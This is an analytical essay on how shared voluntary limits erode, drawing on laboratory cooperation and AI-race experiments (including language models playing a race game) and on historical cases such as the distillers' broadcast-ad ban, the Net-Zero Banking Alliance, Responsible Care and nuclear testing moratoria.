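The developers in Han's model copy whichever strategy has earned the most, but people in laboratory experiments are less single-minded about money. Many hold back at their own expense, though mostly on condition that others do too, and their restraint tends to decline over time.

### How shared restraint erodes

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 Zurich students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or contribute them to a common project, which returned 0.4 tokens to every member for each token contributed. Each contribution of one token therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution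 by the other three. A die roll determined whose table would count in each group, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing, however much others gave. Another 14 per cent roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and gave less when the others went above that. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less.

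That shortfall is enough to undo cooperation. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, collected the same tables from 140 students and found a similar mix, with 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders. On average, students were willing to give about 1 token plus 0.425 times the others' average contribution. If everyone starts by giving 8 tokens and then follows this rule, contributions fall to 4.4 in the next round, then to 2.8 and 2.1.

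When the same students played ten rounds, with new groups each time, contributions fell more slowly than that, from about 8 tokens to about 2. This was because people revised their expectations gradually and at first gave more than their tables implied. In simulations, contributions stayed at 8 if everyone matched what they expected others to give, but declined if everyone matched imperfectly, even with no free riders in the group.

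A limit shared by several firms could erode in the same way, without any of them openly abandoning it, if each firm interpreted the limit slightly in its own favour and then adjusted to the laxer practice it saw at the others.

### A race between two players

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is closer to AI developers' situation. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the pledge model, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They paid participants £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

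Two participants, each playing a company, chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

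A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The loser did not face this risk. The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
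|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player starts with Safe, then copies a rival who always chooses Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

*The player's average earnings, in units.*

At the two higher risk levels, both players do much better if both hold back. But a player who chooses Unsafe in just one round against a rival who always holds back wins the whole prize at little risk.

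Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, although Domingos and Han had predicted that they would choose it less often at the higher risk. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict their choices either.

In the 10 per cent condition, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. That condition is hard to compare with the others because 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent condition. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

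The rival's last move mattered more, but Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their predictions had failed. By their main estimates, a participant who would choose Unsafe half the time after the rival chose Safe would choose it 65 to 70 per cent of the time after the rival chose Unsafe. In another of their models, which accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, that figure is 57 per cent and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger estimate may therefore come from differences between pairs.

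The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind went with an increase in the chance of choosing Unsafe, equivalent to a rise from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent. This was barely significant in a model that included the participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that left it out (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe was lower when they were further behind. These are only associations, since a player's position depends on what both players did earlier.

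### What the evolutionary model adds

Domingos and Han built a model to explain why people might respond to a rival in this way. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. As in the pledge model, players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. When this tendency is strong, the most common strategy is always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting with Unsafe and then copying at 60 per cent, and starting with Safe and then copying at 90 per cent.

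The last row of the table helps to explain the result at 90 per cent. A player who starts with Safe and then copies a reckless rival loses the race by half a step but keeps 17 units. Choosing Unsafe from the start would tie the race but carry a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, for an average of 7 units.

The model gives a reason why aggressive first moves can persist at moderate risk, but it predicts people's choices poorly unless it includes a lot of randomness. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the version with strong pressure predicts that players choose Unsafe 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels, but they actually chose it 64, 56 and 56 per cent of the time. In the version that fits best, success hardly affects what players copy. A player who meets someone earning 50 units more adopts that person's strategy only 62 per cent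 of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had seven AI language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the 56 per cent for human players. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Flash-Lite chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

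These averages hide large differences in how people and the models made their choices. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people's choices changed little with the risk. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's, but only a weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's. People also varied more in how they played. Similar sequences of play fell into eleven patterns, all of which occurred among the human participants, while three covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games.

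Races with three to five players used only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so the figures do not isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

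These results are weak evidence about companies. In the models tested for this, changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Language models also have no investors to answer to and lose nothing if their imaginary company fails.

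Their paper also refits the regression from the human experiment and gets almost identical results. The refit uses the same participants' data, so it checks the calculation but does not replicate the finding.

### Promises that nobody enforces

None of these races let players make promises, so they can't show whether a promise would have slowed the spread of Unsafe choices. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied promises in a simpler game. The first player can end the game, which gives both players $5, or let the second player decide. The second player can then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives the first player $12 unless it comes up 1. A first player who gets nothing cannot tell whether the second player took the $14 or rolled a 1.

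In theory, a promise to roll is worthless because nothing holds the second player to it. Yet second players who could send a message beforehand often promised to roll, and promising made them more likely to do so. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to people's wish to avoid the guilt of letting down someone they believe is counting on them.

The effect does not seem to depend on being watched. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment under stricter anonymity, meant to rule out concern for what an outside observer would think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

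Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, concluded instead that people want to keep their word for its own sake. He switched some partners after they had exchanged messages, so that a player could face someone who was counting on a promise made by somebody else. The other person's expectations could not explain the effect of promises. If he is right, a company's promise may weaken when the managers who made it leave, because their successors never gave their own word, even though they know that others rely on the promise.

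An experiment on self-imposed limits would ideally compare binding and non-binding promises in the same race. Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the extensions still to be tested. The game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has one feature such an experiment would need, a delay between promise and performance. Players agree to pay for a set number of each other's future moves across coloured tiles, but nothing forces them to pay later. A player may also break the agreement unintentionally by running out of chips. This resembles the problem in Green and Porter's cartel, whose members could not tell cheating from bad luck.

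### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a different obstacle in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten could contribute money to prevent a disaster that would hurt every member. Some groups knew exactly how much they had to raise, while others knew only that the amount fell within a certain range.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a disaster would cost each of ten players 15, and the group can prevent it by raising 100. If the other nine have each given 10, the last player gains by giving 10 too, because that avoids a loss of 15.

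Uncertainty about the threshold can turn something like the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120, each unit given within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.375 to the giver but costs 1, so players who care only about money give nothing. The same unit is worth 3.75 to the whole group, and all ten players would be better off if each gave 12 and removed the danger.

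The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold contributed enough to avoid the disaster, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do made little difference. A clear threshold therefore seems to help even when people disagree about how bad it would be to cross it, which is a reason to worry about ambiguous capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks.

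### How far the results carry over to firms and states

The stakes in these games were small. Students in the Zurich experiments earned about $20 to $30, and the prize in the AI race was £2. A person may give up £2 to be fair or to keep a promise, but a manager who gives up a year's lead may lose the company. On the other hand, a setback in the race cost a participant only a few pounds, so participants may have taken risks they would refuse if their livelihood depended on the outcome. The setback also hurt nobody else, so the experiment cannot show how people weigh a disaster that would harm outsiders.

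Short games between strangers may also make restraint look more fragile than it is. Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled their groups after every round, so participants had little chance to build a reputation or retaliate. A few large firms that watch each other for years have more chance to do both and, according to the theory of repeated games, more reason to hold back.

Firms and governments also decide through groups of people. *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?* (Morone and Temerario, 2016) used a version of the Zurich tables with pairs who had to decide together. More than a third of the pairs were conditional cooperators and 18 per cent were free riders. Both shares are lower than among the individual students in Zurich, but different people took part, so the gap may not come from deciding together. Two people choosing jointly are also very different from a board that answers to shareholders.

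The experiments are better evidence about why people keep or drop limits than about how often real limits fail. They cannot show how many years a firm's limit will last, because a laboratory race ends within the hour and no participant has to answer to new owners or a new government for keeping a costly promise.

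## How long have industries' voluntary limits lasted?

American distillers kept their advertisements off the radio for 60 years and off television for 48, although no law required it. Other voluntary limits have lasted only months, and some that are still formally in effect seem to restrain nobody.

| Limit | Adopted | Gain from breaking it | First to break it or leave | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
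| Distillers' ban on broadcast advertising | 1936 (radio), 1948 (television) | Customers lost to beer | Domecq, about 1991; Seagram, 1996 | 60 and 48 years |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 2021 | Relief from political and legal attack; some energy business | Goldman Sachs, first of the big American banks, 2024 | 4½ years |
| Chemical industry's Responsible Care | 1989 | Savings on pollution control | Nobody openly | Still running in 2026 |
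| Biologists' pause on some DNA experiments | 1974 | Discoveries and patents | Nobody known | 7 months |

### The distillers and television

Distillers gave up radio advertising three years after Prohibition ended. Their trade association says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* (1996) that they were politically vulnerable and offered the ban as a peace gesture. They extended it to television in 1948. Broadcast Law Blog's *Will You Drink to That* (2007) adds that many broadcasters came to believe the government had forbidden liquor advertising, which must have helped the ban last.

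Brewers and winemakers never adopted the distillers' ban. This mattered little while spirits sold well, but spirits sales peaked in 1979 and had fallen by about a third by 1996. Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) reports that spirits' share of the American alcohol market fell from 44 to 29 per cent between 1970 and 1995, while beer's rose from 45 to 59 per cent. Health worries and stricter drink-driving laws also hurt spirits, so it is unclear how much television advertising would have helped. In 1995 brewers spent $626 million on television, nearly three times what distillers spent on all advertising, according to industry figures in the Los Angeles Times (1997). The ban lasted 48 years on television, but it was under serious strain for only about the last 17.

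Allied Domecq had broken the ban before Seagram did. It had advertised a brandy on Spanish-language channels for five years, the Los Angeles Times' *Hard-Liquor Firms Urged to Stay on Wagon* (1996) reported, but this had caused little controversy and the ban had survived.

In the autumn of 1995, Seagram's managers wrote a 27-page plan to move quietly onto cable and local stations without announcing that they were abandoning the industry's ban. When a whisky ad appeared on cable the next spring, the company called it a "message" during a sponsored event, because the industry's code barred commercials but allowed sponsorship (Los Angeles Times, 1996). Seagram thus tried reinterpreting the limit before openly breaking it in June, when it announced that it would advertise on television and ran a commercial on a Texas station.

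Two smaller competitors soon followed. United Distillers, which made Johnnie Walker, stayed off the air but defended Seagram's right to advertise. In November 1996 the trade association's board, whose members sold about 90 per cent of the country's spirits, voted unanimously to end the ban. The vote came only about eight months after the first cable spot, which suggests that many distillers already wanted to end the ban and had been waiting for someone else to take the blame.

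The distillers also had less to fear than in 1936. President Clinton told the industry to "get back on the ban", but a bill to make the ban law had stalled, and in May 1996 the Supreme Court had made truthful advertising harder to restrict. The Cato Institute's article also mentions a calculation that if public anger led the government to restrict beer advertising too, the distillers would still end up on equal terms with the brewers.

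Another voluntary limit then had some of the same effect, because ABC, CBS and Fox refused liquor commercials, partly out of concern that a backlash might endanger their revenue from beer commercials. By 1997 distillers still spent only 2.2 per cent of their advertising money on broadcasting, according to the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency. NBC dropped its own refusal in December 2001 but restored it three months later, after two congressional committees threatened hearings, according to *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

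Cable channels had less to lose from airing spirits advertisements. *Still Growing After All These Years* (Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, 2006) counted 1,973 of these advertisements on cable in 2001 and 46,854 in 2005.

### The banks' climate alliance

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance began with 43 banks in April 2021, when investors and governments were pressing banks for climate promises. Members pledged to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members holding over 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

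*Business as Usual* (2024), a study of euro-area loans by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, found that banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks had. These banks therefore had little business to win back by leaving. Competitive pressure could have explained why members left if they had been turning away many borrowers, such as oil companies, and losing the interest and fees on those loans, perhaps to rivals.

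The political and legal pressure was easier to see. In October 2022, nineteen Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership in the alliance. Texas and other states refused some government business to financial firms that they accused of boycotting energy companies. Some members of Congress also alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). Shared limits are especially vulnerable to this accusation because an agreement among competitors to refuse customers can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose. The alliance let each bank set its own targets, which weakened both the antitrust accusation and the limit itself.

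The timing also suggests that politics mattered more than the profits from lending to oil companies. That lending was attractive in 2022, when energy prices were high, yet the six big American banks stayed in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five had left by 7 January 2025. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the departures began in the United States and then spread to Canada. Japanese banks left next, followed by HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the summer.

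American politics explains those later exits less well, although most of these banks also did business in the United States. Barclays said it left because, with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. This resembles the example of the ten firms, in which one exit removed the others' reason to stay.

The remaining members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance tried to save it by loosening its terms. In April 2025 it issued more flexible guidance on climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). The Dutch bank Triodos then left because it found the new terms too weak. In August the steering group asked members whether to replace the alliance with published guidance, and on 3 October it announced that they had agreed.

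The vote did not cancel each bank's own promises. HSBC kept its aim of net zero by 2050 when it left, but Wells Fargo dropped its target for the emissions it financed after leaving. The number of departures is therefore a poor measure of how much restraint ended with the alliance.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

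The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but could decide how much. Companies graded their own progress, and one board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

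King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict. Firms that did worse on this measure were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. This gap is small compared with the usual variation in a firm's yearly change, which was about 0.4.

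The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left. In a separate comparison with the years before 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

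A company with a stubborn pollution problem may join the programme to get help or better publicity. It would then pollute more than others even if the programme had no effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. In one method, they predicted membership from conditions at a firm's other plants. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure at a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join, but that pressure should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

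On this basis, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the effect equalled more than three years of lost progress. The method fails if a company uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana, which seems quite possible. The estimate also changed with the sample and the measure. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger covered 2,735 plants and found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in the intensity of air pollution, but only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that members did not clean up faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that joining made them dirtier.

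Both studies cover years when no outsider had to check members' claims. From 2005, the association required members to be certified by an independent auditor. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) compares participating and other plants, 1,136 in total, before and after the change and reports no statistically significant effect on accidents.

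A likely explanation is that auditors mainly check whether a company has the required management system. A company can have an excellent system for setting targets and still set easy ones, so an audit helps only if the rule sets a requirement that a company could fail.

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Both cover only members, so readers cannot separate the programme's effect from the industry's general trend.

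Barnett and King (2008) found that the programme reduced the damage that trouble at a participating company did to the wider industry. Members may therefore have had a reason to keep it going whether or not it reduced pollution.

### A pause that lasted seven months

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a modified bacterium might spread a dangerous gene. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have given them DNA from animal viruses.

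A scientist who ignored the request to pause could have made an important discovery first. There was also money to be made. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which became very profitable. Yet no breach came to light, and Berg later recalled that researchers had respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still not be done.

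The pause was easier to keep than the distillers' ban for several reasons. It covered only some experiments, and few laboratories yet had the skills and materials to do them. The letter proposed an international meeting, so scientists could expect a decision within months. No laboratory would fall behind the others if they all waited. Most of the American researchers also depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could punish a breach even before it had formal rules.

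The NIH issued those rules in June 1976. They applied only to the research it funded, and a scientist who broke them could lose that funding. But in early 1977, a team at the University of California in San Francisco broke them while competing with a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene. The team used a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

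The official limits faced two pressures that the 1974 pause had not, so comparing them is not a fair test of voluntary and official limits. The first was greater commercial competition. Genentech, founded in 1976 to make drugs with the new technique, was also trying to make insulin. The second was years of reassuring evidence, and the NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978 as experiments continued without the feared accidents.

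### Sanctions, monitoring and the threat of a law

The distillers and the chemical companies both wanted to avoid government regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their theory, people who want stricter rules must spend time and money to get them. If an industry offers them part of what they want, the rest may not be worth the effort.

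Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to campaigners and that winning it would cost them 4. If the industry adopts a voluntary limit worth 6 to them, a law would add only 4, which is what the campaign would cost, so they have nothing to gain by campaigning. Both sides save the expense of a political fight. If the cost of campaigning falls to 2, the industry has to offer 8. If it rises to 9, an offer of 1 is enough. A limit adopted for this reason should therefore loosen when the threat of a law recedes, as the distillers' limit did.

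Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to cut toxic emissions. They used membership of conservation groups in each American state as a measure of the threat, and found that emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged. Those states may differ in other ways, such as how willing companies' managers and customers are to pay for cleaner production.

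Reviews of voluntary programmes have found mixed results. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found substantial reductions in pollution and others that found none or an increase, and note that much of the American evidence dates from the 1990s. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found that participants did not improve more than non-participants. Programmes in which companies monitored themselves did particularly badly. In a 2013 review of agreements between governments and businesses, Anna Bryden and colleagues concluded that these can work if they have clear targets, independent monitoring and real penalties for staying out or failing to comply.

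A penalty can also change who joins. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003. The forestry programme, which had expelled members, attracted cleaner companies than average, while Responsible Care attracted dirtier ones. If a programme never expels anyone, a poor performer gets the benefit of its reputation without having to improve.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American electricity companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants. It had twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Its members faced unusually little competition because regulation protected their markets.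 The same design might work less well among companies competing for customers.

Few associations go that far, partly because competitors who jointly punish another company risk prosecution under antitrust law. An outside body can punish companies more safely, but threats do not always help. In a 2010 article, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them often, but less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Frequent inspection may help keep a willing company honest, but a company that promises only to escape a penalty has little reason to follow through.

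### Which limits people remember

These four limits are famous, so they are a poor guide to how long a typical one lasts. Newspapers report a dramatic exit or a president's angry speech, but rarely that a company has kept a restriction for another year or that an association has quietly deleted one from its website. Industries that adopt codes are also unusual. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and the government regarded an industry as unsafe or untrustworthy.

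Looking only at limits now in force overstates how long limits usually last. Suppose industries adopt ten limits every year, of which nine last two years and one lasts forty. After forty years, 18 short-lived limits and 40 long-lived ones would be in force at any time. About 69 per cent of the limits in force would be long-lived, although 90 per cent of all those adopted last only two years.

Even when a limit lasts, it is hard to tell whether it worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could study the chemical industry's Responsible Care program because many companies stayed out and could be compared with members. In more concentrated industries, nearly every company tends to join at about the same time, as with some of AI companies' voluntary pledges, so there is no comparison group.

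A fair estimate would require a list of every limit that industries adopted in a given year, including the obscure ones, and a record of what happened to each. No such list seems to exist for industry as a whole.

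## How long have states' self-imposed limits lasted?

States have rarely given up weapons or weapons tests without a treaty. The table lists the best-known cases. It also includes two limits on government borrowing, where the main pressure to break them usually comes from voters rather than from a rival.

| Limit | What it cost | Could its makers observe their rivals? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
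| Nuclear testing pause, 1958 | Delays to new warheads | Yes, except for small underground tests | Soviet Union resumed after 2 years 10 months |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Little | Hardly | A treaty replaced it in 1975 |
| Soviet testing moratorium, 1985 | Delays to new warheads while the United States tested | Yes | Expired; tests resumed after almost 19 months |
| Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Little for the United States, more for Russia | Hardly | Partly kept |
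| American testing pause, 1992 | Little, according to the weapons laboratories | Yes, except for very small tests | In force in October 2026 |
| European deficit limit, 1997 | Spending cuts or tax rises in a slump | Yes | Ministers did not enforce it in 2003 and amended it in 2005 |
| German debt brake, 2009 | Less public investment, later less defence | Not needed | Parliament amended it in 2025 |

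### The testing pause of 1958

In August 1958 the only nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were about to negotiate a test ban. President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed. The talks opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union went on testing for a few days. Eisenhower protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) and considered himself released from his offer, but he still did not resume testing.

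The United States and Britain later extended the testing pause to the end of 1959, and the Soviet government promised not to test until another country did. Time magazine observed that the Americans now had to either let the pause continue or accept the propaganda loss of being the first to resume. Time also reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, wanted to resume testing underground because he thought the country could not risk falling behind.

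In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) let the American pledge lapse. He declared the United States free to resume testing, promised to announce any resumption in advance, and said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory then carried out about 35 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, according to a 1987 report by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt. Whether these experiments counted as tests depended on how a test was defined.

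France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Taken literally, the Soviet promise ended with the first French test. But the Soviet Union waited another eighteen months, so the French tests look more like an excuse than the cause. It resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. A series of that size takes a long time to prepare, so Soviet leaders had probably decided to resume well before they announced it. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

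The pause was probably harder on the Soviet Union, which had carried out fewer than half as many tests as the United States beforehand. A freeze preserves the leader's advantage, so the side behind has more reason to end it.

The limits that followed depended on which tests could be observed. In February 1960, in *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1960) had proposed ending tests only in environments that the parties could effectively control. The 1963 treaty followed the same principle. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed most underground tests.

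### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, at first until the end of the year, and invited the United States to do the same. In March 1986, a day after President Reagan again refused a mutual ban, Gorbachev promised not to test until the next American explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The United States tested that month and again in April. The Los Angeles Times' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium : Soviets to Resume A-Tests in Wake of U.S. Blasts* reported that the Soviet government then declared itself free of its commitment. But it did not test, and it extended the moratorium twice more.

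By December the United States had tested 24 times, according to a Soviet count reported in the Los Angeles Times (1986). Gorbachev's threat to resume testing had little force because the Reagan administration preferred that both sides test rather than neither. It regarded testing as necessary to keep its deterrent working. In a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, a promise to hold back if the rival does can work because each side prefers joint restraint to joint defection. Such a promise could not work here because the administration did not have that preference.

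The moratorium may have put the Soviet Union at little disadvantage at first. NATO believed the country had already finished the tests it needed for two new missiles, according to a newsletter cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. Western diplomats also told Reuters that it could prepare an explosion within a week of an order, so it had not lost much readiness (*Soviet N-test ‘ready in week’*, Papers Past).

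A US government analysis in the Reagan Library (1986) concluded that Gorbachev had designed the August extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. It added that his unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public suggested pressure at home to resume.

The Soviet Union gave in to that pressure. On 8 December 1986, a group of senior Soviet officials proposed announcing that Soviet nuclear tests would resume after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). They also wanted to inform the United Nations and several friendly governments beforehand. The plan let the Soviet Union end its limit while making the United States appear responsible. The Americans tested in early February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

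Each side could see what the other was doing. Papers Past's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reports that American scientists had set up monitoring equipment at the main Soviet test site, and that Soviet officials told them to switch it off before Soviet nuclear testing resumed. Good information helps a conditional promise only if both sides want the outcome the promise offers.

### The American pause since 1992

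Gorbachev declared another moratorium in October 1991, and this time the United States followed. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests for nine months and allowed a small number afterwards to check the safety and reliability of warheads. It prohibited all tests from October 1996 unless another country tested. President Clinton never carried out the permitted tests, and the last American nuclear explosion was on 23 September 1992.

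India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. India's tests lifted that law's prohibition, but the United States has not resumed testing in the 28 years since. It signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force.

The most likely reason the United States has not resumed nuclear testing is that it loses little by not testing. It has carried out 1,030 of the world's 2,056 tests, according to American data cited in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, by the Russian news agency TASS, and it now checks its warheads with computer models and non-explosive experiments. In *Experts*, Losey (2025) found that specialists agreed that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and use their tests to catch up. As the leader, the United States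 therefore benefits from the freeze, as it did in 1958.

President Trump put the pause in doubt on 29 October 2025, when he ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought the order was about missiles. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions, according to Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026).

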